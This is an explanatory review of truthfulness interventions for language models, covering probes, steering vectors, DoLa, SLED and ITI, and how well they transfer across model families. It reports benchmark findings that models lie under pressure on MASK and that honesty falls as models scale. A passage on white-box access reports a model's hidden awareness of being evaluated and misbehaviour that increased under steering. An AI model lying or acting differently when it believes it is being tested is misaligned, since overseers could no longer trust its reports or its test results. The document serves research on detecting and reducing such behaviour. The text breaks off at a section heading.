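# Do truthfulness interventions transfer across architectures, scales and model families?

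## What are these methods, and what counts as transfer?

Truthfulness interventions are techniques that use a language model's internal computations to detect or reduce false or dishonest output. Some classify the numbers the model computes while it processes a statement. Others alter those numbers while the model produces an answer, or change the rule it uses to pick the next word. They do not change the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so trying them takes little compute. Researchers first demonstrated most of them on a few small, openly released models. Transfer to other models can mean several things, and a method may transfer in one sense but not in another.

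### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so if the vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the update is (0.1, 0.4), the next layer receives (0.6, 0.6).

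This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. (The word also refers to intermediate results inside a layer, such as the output of a single attention head.) Real activations have far more than two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studies a model with 7 billion parameters in which each activation has 3,584. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

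A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An MoE model's size can therefore mean either its total number of parameters or the much smaller number active for any one token. Both designs have a residual stream, so the same tools can be applied to either. But in an MoE model, neighbouring tokens may have passed through different experts before reaching the same layer.

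### Reading, steering and re-weighting

A probe reads. It is a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs a label such as true or false, and the model runs exactly as it would without it. Most probes are linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The probe labels a statement true if its score is positive. If w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, a statement with activation (1.2, 0.4) scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe labels it true. A statement with activation (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8, so the probe labels it false.

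To find w and b, researchers run the model over statements whose truth they already know, save the activations and fit the classifier to them. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements that place a city in a country or translate a Spanish word, and took the activation at each statement's final punctuation mark. The paper also proposed a simpler way to find w than the usual logistic regression, which is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

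Steering pushes. It adds a fixed direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The steering vector v sets the direction, and α sets the strength. Suppose true statements have an average activation of (1.2, 0.4) and false ones (0.2, 0.8). The difference, v = (1.0, −0.4), points from false to true. Adding it with α = 1 to the false statement's activation from the example above gives (1.3, 0.5) and raises the probe's score from −0.8 to 1.6. With α = 0.25, the result is (0.55, 0.8), and the score rises only to −0.2.

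Whether the model's answer changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. Marks and Tegmark fitted two probes to the same statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, one by logistic regression and one by the difference of averages, then tried both on Spanish translations. The two had very similar accuracy as classifiers but differed widely as steering vectors. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic direction reached 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77. Accuracy as a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a direction will steer the model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered selected attention heads in *Inference-Time Intervention* and found that truthfulness traded off against helpfulness as they varied the steering strength, α.

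Layer-contrast decoding re-weights the model's next-token probabilities without changing its activations. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The method favours tokens whose probability rises between that earlier layer and the last. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version. In its example, the tempting wrong answer, "Seattle", is probable at every depth, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers.

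In an invented example, the earlier layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.05, while the last layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding picks Seattle. The ratios of late to early probability are 1 and 8, so the contrast picks Olympia. Ratios alone would favor absurd tokens whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, so Chuang and colleagues consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer. The method needs no truth direction, but someone still has to choose which earlier layers to compare against.

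### Truthfulness, honesty and how researchers measure them

A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when it says what it internally represents as true, whether or not it is. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a myth. If GPT-3 represented the myth as fact, its answer was untruthful but honest. If it represented the claim as a myth and repeated it anyway, the answer was neither truthful nor honest. A model could also represent the myth as fact but, when instructed to reassure a customer, reply that the habit is harmless, which would be truthful but dishonest. An intervention that brings answers into line with internal representations would leave the first answer unchanged, correct the second and make the third false.

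TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer them falsely because of a common misconception. In the version with free-text answers, people or a specially trained judge model mark each answer, and "no comment" counts as truthful, so researchers usually report how informative the answers are as well. The multiple-choice versions need no judge. The tester computes how probable the model rates each reference answer:

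- MC1 pits one correct answer against several false ones, and the model gets the point only if the correct answer is the likeliest.
- MC2 pools all the reference answers and takes the true ones' share of the total probability.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 to a question's true answers and 0.04 and 0.01 to its false ones, it fails MC1, because 0.04 is higher than 0.03, and scores 0.5 on MC2. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's creators, now recommends a simpler test with one true and one false option.

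The usual test for honesty is MASK. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Neutral prompts elicit the model's "belief", meaning the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. A pressure prompt then supplies a reason to claim something else. A judge model extracts the value of the proposition from each response, and a mismatch between the belief and the answer under pressure counts as a lie. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples without a lie. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief do not count as lies, so they raise the score.

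Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the accuracy of beliefs rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A larger model can therefore score higher on TruthfulQA just because it knows more, so a higher score there is little evidence of how it would do on MASK.

The common measure for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If two true statements score 1.5 and 0.2, and three false ones score 0.4, −0.8 and −1.1, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. A probe can therefore keep a high AUROC on new data even when its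 scores have shifted so far relative to its cut-off that it labels nearly everything true.

### What counts as transfer

Method transfer means that the same procedure, fitted afresh on a new model, works there too. Researchers collect new activations, compute a new w or v and test the result. In practice, they apply probes to new models this way, and Wu and Wei assume that each new model needs its own probe. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical reason to expect method transfer to work. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. Telling the two apart helped the model predict later tokens, and a linear separation of true from false emerged. If ordinary training text has the same property, many models should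 develop some such direction, though not necessarily the same one.

In direct transfer, a probe or vector fitted on one model is applied to another. Activations can differ in length between models, and a probe with 3,584 weights cannot multiply an activation with 8,192 entries. Even when the lengths match, the seventeenth entry in one model's activations need not correspond to the seventeenth in another's if the two were trained separately. (Fine-tuned copies of a single model are a partial exception, because they start from the same parameters.) Direct transfer therefore usually needs a conversion step. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from a small model's activations to a larger model's, and use it to convert the small model's steering vectors. Fitting the map requires activations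 from both models, so this method still needs access to the larger one.

Dataset transfer keeps the model fixed and changes the data. It tests whether a probe has learned truth or something that correlated with truth in its training set, such as plausibility. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for statements about where cities are, but −0.63 for the negated versions, because "France" is still the most likely continuation of "Paris is not in". A probe that had learned plausibility would seem to track truth on the plain statements but tend to fail on the negated ones. Refitting it on other models with the same plain statements could reproduce the error in each one.

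Even when a method transfers, its settings may not. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, chose the layer and strength for ordinary single-layer steering by trying many combinations on a quarter of MASK. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best combination was layer 10 with strength 2. Neither number has an obvious equivalent in other models. Layer 10 is early in an 80-layer model, and a steering vector that has a large effect in one model may have a negligible effect in another whose activations have much larger norms. Researchers can partly correct for these differences by copying the relative depth instead of the layer number, or by measuring strength in standard deviations of the activations, as Li and colleagues do. Where these corrections fail, each new model requires another search using labelled data.

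A hypothetical example shows how the answers differ. A team fits a truth probe to model A's activations on statements about cities. Model A has 32 layers, and the probe works best at layer 14. The team then turns to model B, which has 80 layers and comes from another developer.

| Test | AUROC | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| A's probe on unseen city statements in A | 0.95 | The starting point |
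| New probe fitted in B at B's best layer | 0.97 | Method transfer succeeds |
| New probe fitted in B at layer 14 | 0.68 | The layer number does not carry over |
| New probe fitted in B at layer 35, the same relative depth | 0.96 | Relative depth does |
| A's probe, converted and used in B | 0.55 | Direct transfer fails |
| B's best probe on claims about companies | 0.58 | Dataset transfer fails |

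Saying that the probe "works on model B" would be accurate, but a firm that used the probe to check claims about companies would do little better than chance.

Real results can be similarly mixed. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows up on a deception probe that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The original probe could not run directly on five smaller models because their activations have different lengths. New probes fitted on those models averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from their own datasets and 0.468 on other deception datasets.

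### Why the question arises

Outsiders can study activations freely only in models whose developers have released the parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the internals of the most capable systems as "currently highly limited". Developers can study the internals of their own models. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic used probes on its Mythos Preview model to look for evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use. Its analysis of the internals found unspoken signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put it into words at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic also steered against representations of evaluation awareness and saw some forms of misbehaviour increase. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access. For now, independent evidence about truthfulness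 methods must come mostly from open models.

The early demonstrations used few model families. Li and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA and two models that other groups had fine-tuned from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Chuang and colleagues used four sizes of LLaMA. Marks and Tegmark used only its successor, LLaMA-2, and cautioned that some of their results might not apply to all language models.

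## Does contrasting a model's layers while it writes improve truthfulness beyond the first Llama models?

DoLa's multiple-choice gains have mostly failed to appear outside the first LLaMA models when researchers score the answers as ordinary probabilities, even though the method should be easy to move to a new model. A researcher only has to choose a range of early layers and a cut-off. DoLa's free-text gains have held up better on Llama 2, and a later method that uses all the layers at once has raised scores in several other families.

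### How DoLa picks a token

A transformer's last step multiplies the final activation by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to an earlier layer's activation:

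q_j = softmax(h_j W)

Here h_j is the activation at layer j, W is the output matrix, and q_j is that layer's prediction. Chuang and colleagues argue that applying W to intermediate layers works without extra training because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations change gradually with depth.

DoLa begins with a set of candidate layers. To choose them, Chuang and colleagues divided each LLaMA model into two to four ranges of layers, kept only the even-numbered layers, and picked a range using validation questions. The 32 layers of LLaMA-7B gave two ranges, 0–15 and 16–31, where layer 0 is the word embedding that enters the first transformer layer. At every model size, the top range worked best on TruthfulQA and the bottom range worked best on FACTOR. In FACTOR, a model must rate the factually correct continuation of a passage above three false ones.

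At each token, DoLa then picks the candidate layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer, N:

M = argmax over j in J of JSD(q_N, q_j)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean distance of two distributions from their average. It is zero when the predictions are identical and largest when they share no tokens. In LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues saw that predictions for names and dates were still changing in the last few layers, while predictions for words such as "was" had settled by the middle layers. They concluded that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge and that contrasting them with an earlier layer would amplify it.

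The score for a token x is the logarithm of its late probability divided by its early one:

F(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) ) if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N, and −∞ otherwise

The cut-off α, which Chuang and colleagues set to 0.1, removes tokens to which the final layer assigns too little probability. A softmax over F gives the new probabilities.

DoLa corrects an error only when the ratio of the false token's probability to the true token's is higher in the early layer than in the final layer. Suppose the final layer gives the false token a probability of 0.5 and the true one 0.4. If the early layer gave them 0.5 and 0.1, dividing the final probabilities by the early ones yields 1 and 4. If these are the only two tokens, DoLa's probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the true token wins. If the early layer gave them 0.001 and 0.0008, both ratios are 500 and the tokens tie. If it gave both 0.001, the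 ratios are 500 and 400, and the false token stays ahead by the same margin as in ordinary decoding.

### The original gains and the missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA. The table's last column combines the judge's ratings of free-text answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
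| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

MC2 rises a great deal at every size, but MC1 rises substantially only in the 7B model. Part of the MC2 gain comes from the scoring. Testers normally score an answer by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens cannot raise the total. DoLa's F is a log ratio, which can be positive. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tests only, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax and added up F itself, because this gave higher scores. A longer answer can then score higher just because it has more tokens. If every token scores +2, a ten-token answer gets 20 and a five-token answer gets 10, regardless of what they claim.

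An appendix to the original paper discloses this choice and gives LLaMA-7B's scores with and without the softmax. Applying the softmax lowers MC2 from 63.8 to 52.2, which removes half of the 23-point gain. MC1 barely changes, from 32.2 to 31.9.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, measured how much answer length alone could raise scores. They shifted the final layer's logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and scored answers by the sum without a softmax. This method uses no earlier layers, yet it raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 41 to 62, the same score as DoLa without the softmax. Across ten models, it gave a higher MC1 than DoLa without the softmax every time, and a higher MC2 on five.

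The free-text results do not have this problem, because Chuang and colleagues generated those answers by always taking the top token, and a softmax does not change which token is on top. However, the combined score for these answers can rise just because a model refuses less. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B gave fewer truthful answers (56.4%, down from 62.5%), but its combined score went up because it answered "I have no comment" 8.2% of the time instead of 38.1%. For LLaMA-7B, the share of truthful answers did rise, from 30.4% to 42.1%.

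Chuang and colleagues also ran two small tests of DoLa outside the LLaMA family. On MosaicML's MPT-7B, DoLa raised the share of truthful free-text answers from 37.3% to 53.4%. On GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 335 million parameters, it lowered accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that a model this small has too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ in a useful way.

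### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and ran DoLa on ten models with 6.9 to 72 billion parameters. They counted each Llama generation as a separate family, alongside Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen 2. For each model, they tried four ranges of layers with α at 0.1, then six values of α between 0 and 0.9 in the best range. They chose which setting to report after seeing the scores, taking the one with the highest MC1, which should make DoLa look better than it is. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding and for DoLa, and the FACTOR scores cover only its news passages.

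| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
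| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia clearly improve on TruthfulQA, but Pythia loses three points on FACTOR. The other eight models stay the same or get worse.

Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. An appendix lists Qwen 2 7B's MC1 under ordinary decoding as 35.5 instead of 39, which turns its small loss into a small gain, and the baselines for the two 70B Llama models also differ between the tables. Qwen 2 72B's loss on MC1 appears in both tables. Its 17-point fall on MC2 is partly due to α being chosen to maximise MC1, which set it at 0.5. With α at 0.1, MC2 was 60, only three points below ordinary decoding.

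Even Llama 1's gain depends on α. It appears when α is 0, which means no cut-off, but when α is 0.1 the model's MC1 is 25.5, no better than the 25.7 of ordinary decoding. Chuang and colleagues report using 0.1, yet their scores with the softmax (31.9 and 52.2) almost equal those Da Silva and colleagues obtained at 0 (31.8 and 52.0). Perhaps the two groups' code applies the cut-off differently.

The same paper also tests steering vectors for everyday tasks such as producing antonyms or naming a country's capital. A function vector sums the average outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain worked examples of a task. A task vector is a whole activation taken from such a prompt. Inserting either one should make the model do the task without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks on up to 36 models from 14 families and counted how often a vector recovered at least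 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Function vectors reached that threshold in 20% of the model-task pairs with default settings and in 52% with a full search over settings. Task vectors reached it in 35%. These experiments do not test truthfulness, but they make it less likely that DoLa's trouble is specific to contrasting layers.

### Does the early layer hold anything to contrast with?

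Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens on TruthfulQA, and found that both stayed low through most of the model and then rose sharply at the same layer. In the example that motivated DoLa, the wrong answer, "Seattle", is probable from the start, while the correct answer is "Olympia". If neither answer is probable until late, the earlier layers contain no error to subtract.

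The results for Mistral and OLMo fit this closely. With α at 0, DoLa left Mistral's MC1 at 31.58 and OLMo's at 25.09, the same as ordinary decoding to two decimal places. The formula predicts this when the early layer is uninformative. If that layer spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, F equals log q_N plus a constant, log 32,000, which is about 10.4. The softmax cancels the constant and returns the final layer's probabilities. Without the softmax, every token adds 10.4 to its answer's total, which brings back the length bias. Mistral's MC2 was 48 with ordinary decoding, 48 with DoLa, and 63 with DoLa without the softmax.

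The explanation accounts less well for which models benefit. Da Silva and colleagues describe the simultaneous rise as common to the models they plotted, apparently including Llama 1 and Pythia, which DoLa did help. Two tokens can also begin to rise at the same layer but at different rates, and the contrast depends on those rates. A layer that is merely uninformative also can't explain why Qwen 2 72B got worse. Its early predictions presumably contained something useful, which the contrast subtracted.

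Why models differ remains unclear. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent developers use, which continues training on higher-quality text at a low learning rate. But in OLMo, whose developers release intermediate versions, they found the late rise after only 100 billion tokens, well before the second stage. They also compared the models' depth, number of attention heads, vocabulary size and several other features, but found no pattern. In Gemma 2 9B, unlike the others, the top token was already near probability 1.0 in the early layers. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger model, which may or may not be the cause.

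### Other ways to choose the early layer

If the problem is that the method picks the wrong layer, a better selection rule might fix it. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, objected that DoLa treats the last layer as the most reliable and uses it to choose the early layer. Their version chooses the early layer by its entropy (how spread out its prediction is) and extrapolates the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer.

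In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) kept DoLa's formula but used attention to choose which layer to contrast with the last. They tried three rules, which pick the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's, the layer whose attention is most spread out, or the layer whose attention is most concentrated. They tested ten dense models: the four original LLaMA sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Microsoft's Phi-2. On LLaMA-7B, the "most concentrated" rule reached an MC2 of 62.8, against 56.5 for DoLa and 40.4 for ordinary decoding.

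They also report that plain DoLa works on models where Da Silva and colleagues found nothing. On FACTOR, most of this conflict comes from the choice of passages. Da Silva and colleagues used only the news passages, and there the two groups agree:

| Model | News, ordinary → DoLa | Wikipedia, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 75.9 | 60.6 → 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 → 75.9 | 63.9 → 67.4 |
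| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.9 → 69.4 | 56.5 → 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 40.4 |

DoLa improves some newer models' scores by three to five points on Wikipedia passages, a gain that a ten-model study using only news could not have detected. In the same table, DoLa severely degrades Gemma 2 2B's performance. The attention-based rules did not prevent this, and scored between 44.0 and 52.7 on the news passages.

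The conflict on TruthfulQA is harder to resolve. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised Mistral's MC1 from 30.8 to 35.1 and its MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3. They print the formula with the softmax, but say they follow DoLa's evaluation protocol, which omits it on this test. Length may play a part in their results. On Mistral, DoLa and all three attention rules score within 0.1 points of each other on both measures, although validation chose the lower half of the model for three of these four methods and the upper half for the fourth. The scores are nearly identical on Llama 3.1 8B too. The choice of layer should matter if the gain came from knowledge that emerges between particular layers, whereas a constant bonus per token would give the same gain whichever layer was picked.

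On the original LLaMA models, the choice does matter. MC2 on LLaMA-7B was six points higher with the "most concentrated" rule than with DoLa. This fits the idea that the early layers of these models provide a useful contrast, while those of newer models mostly do not.

### Using every layer at once

*Self Logits Evolution Decoding*, or SLED, avoids the choice of a layer altogether. The method comes from *SLED* (2024), and it starts from the final layer's logits and adjusts them. For each early layer, it takes the change in logits between that layer and the last. It then compares this change with the one that a training step would make if a given token were the right answer. It does this for each of the k likeliest tokens, discards negative matches, squares the rest, and combines all the layers into one set of weights, m, that adds up to 1. A token gets a large weight if the model's logits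 have been moving towards it through the layers. The final logits of these k tokens then change by a small step (at the standard temperature of 1):

new logit = old logit − r(p − m)

Here p is the token's probability in the final layer and r is a rate that the user sets. In the earlier example, the false token has probability 0.5 and the true one 0.4, so the false token's logit is higher by log(0.5/0.4), about 0.22. If m is 0.2 for the false token and 0.7 for the true one, then with r = 1 the false logit falls by 0.3 and the true one rises by 0.3, so the true logit is now higher by 0.38. SLED rules out every token outside the k most likely by giving it a very low logit, but it can't move the logits of the top k by more than r. This limits the damage from a poor early-layer estimate, whereas DoLa divides by the early layer's probability, however small or strange it is.

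The experiments cover 14 models: Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion, each with and without chat or instruction training; Gemma at 2 and 7 billion; and two versions of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B. SLED raised accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages for all 14, by 2 to 9 points. The Llama 3 70B models gained least, with the base model rising from 78.7 to 80.8. The two Mixtral versions rose from 71.4 to 74.9 and from 70.5 to 75.6, so the method does not require every token to pass through the same parameters.

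On TruthfulQA's MC1, SLED also improved all 14 models, but by only 0.5 to 3.8 points, and half a point is about four of the 817 questions. *SLED* reports an MC2 of 59.4 for Llama 2 7B with ordinary decoding, while Da Silva and colleagues measured 43, or 62 after adding their length bias. For Llama 3 8B, the three figures are 63.0, 49 and 65. *SLED* therefore seems to have scored every method, including ordinary decoding, in a way that rewards length. The comparison between methods may still be fair, but it does not establish that SLED would improve MC1 or MC2 under normal scoring. The FACTOR results are better evidence because the baselines agree with those of other groups. For example, Gemma 7B scores 60.4 in one paper and 60.5 in the other.

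DoLa does badly in the same experiments. Its MC1 is below that of ordinary decoding on 13 of the 14 models, and on Gemma 7B it lowers FACTOR accuracy from 60.4 to 36.1. This is partly because the SLED experiments let DoLa choose among all earlier layers, although it is known to do worse with more candidates. When Sakai and colleagues restricted it to the upper half of Gemma 7B's layers, it raised accuracy on the same passages from 60.5 to 63.3. Gemma uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into predictions, so the logit lens at layer 0 does little more than return the token the model has just read. DoLa selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, so it tends to choose layer 0. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 from the candidates for MPT-7B for this reason.

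Free-text answers are where DoLa's record beyond the first LLaMA models is best. Da Silva and colleagues could not test them, because OpenAI had withdrawn the models that served as judges. The SLED experiments did, on the six Llama 2 models:

| Model | Ordinary | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.0 | 32.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 38.7 | 45.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.3 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
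| Llama 2 13B Chat | 47.1 | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.5 | 32.1 | 43.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 31.3 | 39.9 | 47.7 |

These scores combine truthfulness and informativeness. DoLa gains 4 to 14 points, and because it is the rival method in these experiments, the researchers had no motive to tune it generously. Some of DoLa's gain comes from fewer refusals, as with LLaMA-33B. The share of truthful answers did not rise in the two smaller chat models, but it rose by 3 to 12 points in the other four models. SLED gains 10 to 29 points over ordinary decoding. The SLED experiments included this test only for Llama 2, so they don't show whether the free-text gains extend to families such as Mistral and Qwen.

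Methods now commonly track how a model's predictions change across all its layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and uses the trend to adjust the prediction. It reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are best cases, so they are not a reliable guide to the gain on a new model.

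Google Research's *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* presents SLED as a method that needs neither an external knowledge base nor fine-tuning, but it still has to be fitted to each model. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) uses SLED as a baseline, but SLED's code first had to be upgraded for recent models, and the researchers contacted the original team to reproduce it accurately. They then searched for the best rate r and number of tokens k separately for each model on GSM8K. In SLED's own tests on part of FACTOR, raising r from 2 to 10 with k = 10 lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 68.0 to 50.0, below the 52 of ordinary decoding.

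## Does steering towards truth work in other model families?

Steering has raised truthfulness or honesty scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models when researchers computed a new vector for each model and carefully chose which layers or heads to steer and how strongly. The original methods transfer less well, and in Qwen2.5 models two standard versions have made answers less truthful or less honest than they were without steering.

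### Inference-time intervention

The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way and outputs a short vector, which a matrix converts to the length of the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts only the head outputs that best separate true answers from false ones.

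To find attention heads whose outputs distinguish true answers from false ones, Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs, each a question with a true or false answer. They ran LLaMA-7B over the pairs and saved every head's output at the last token. For each head, they fitted a probe on four-fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, but the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own written answers, which suggested that the model had information about truth that its answers did not use.

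ITI keeps the K heads with the most accurate probes and shifts the output of each one at every new token:

x' = x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is its truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the output moves by 3 units, or 15 standard deviations. A search on LLaMA-7B led to K = 48, about 5% of the heads, and α = 15.

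The choice of θ strongly affected the results. Without steering, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 for answers that were both truthful and informative. With each direction at its best strength, the score was 31.2 for a random direction, 34.8 for the probe's weights, and 42.3 for the difference between the average true and average false output. Li and colleagues therefore used the difference of averages elsewhere, including on Alpaca and Vicuna. The last column of the table shows how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, where 0 means no change.

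| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful | MC1 | Shift on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 1.41 |

This is method transfer, because each model got its own attention heads and steering directions, but both new models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. Even among such similar models, the side effects varied fivefold. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose by 33 points, but its combined score rose by only 22.5 because more of its answers became uninformative.

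### Difference of means and principal components

Most later methods steer the residual stream of a whole layer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow a common recipe. They give the model a question with two options, A and B, and save the activation at the answer letter, once for the option that shows the desired behaviour (h⁺) and once for the other (h⁻). The steering vector is the average difference over the dataset:

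v = mean of (h⁺ − h⁻)

They randomise which letter goes with the desired behaviour, so that the vector does not simply encode "A rather than B".

The main alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. Suppose two honest activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two dishonest ones are (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The difference of means is (6, 0), and PCA also gives the horizontal axis. Now suppose the second number reflects the topic and is 5 or −5 instead of 1 or −1. The difference of means is still (6, 0), but the points now spread out most vertically, so PCA gives the vertical axis, which is unrelated to honesty.

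Before applying PCA, Góral and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting each dishonest activation from its matched honest one, which cancels much of what the two prompts share. PCA doesn't determine the vector's sign, so they choose the sign that makes the honest-minus-dishonest differences point along the vector on average.

A vector can also come from the weights of a logistic regression, and how much this choice matters depends on the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic directions for honesty with differences of means. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.94 (an angle of about 20 degrees) across the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.80 (about 37 degrees) in Qwen3.6-27B. Honest and dishonest activations overlap more in the Qwen model, and the logistic direction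 differs from the difference of means in order to separate them better.

### ITI on newer Llama models and Qwen

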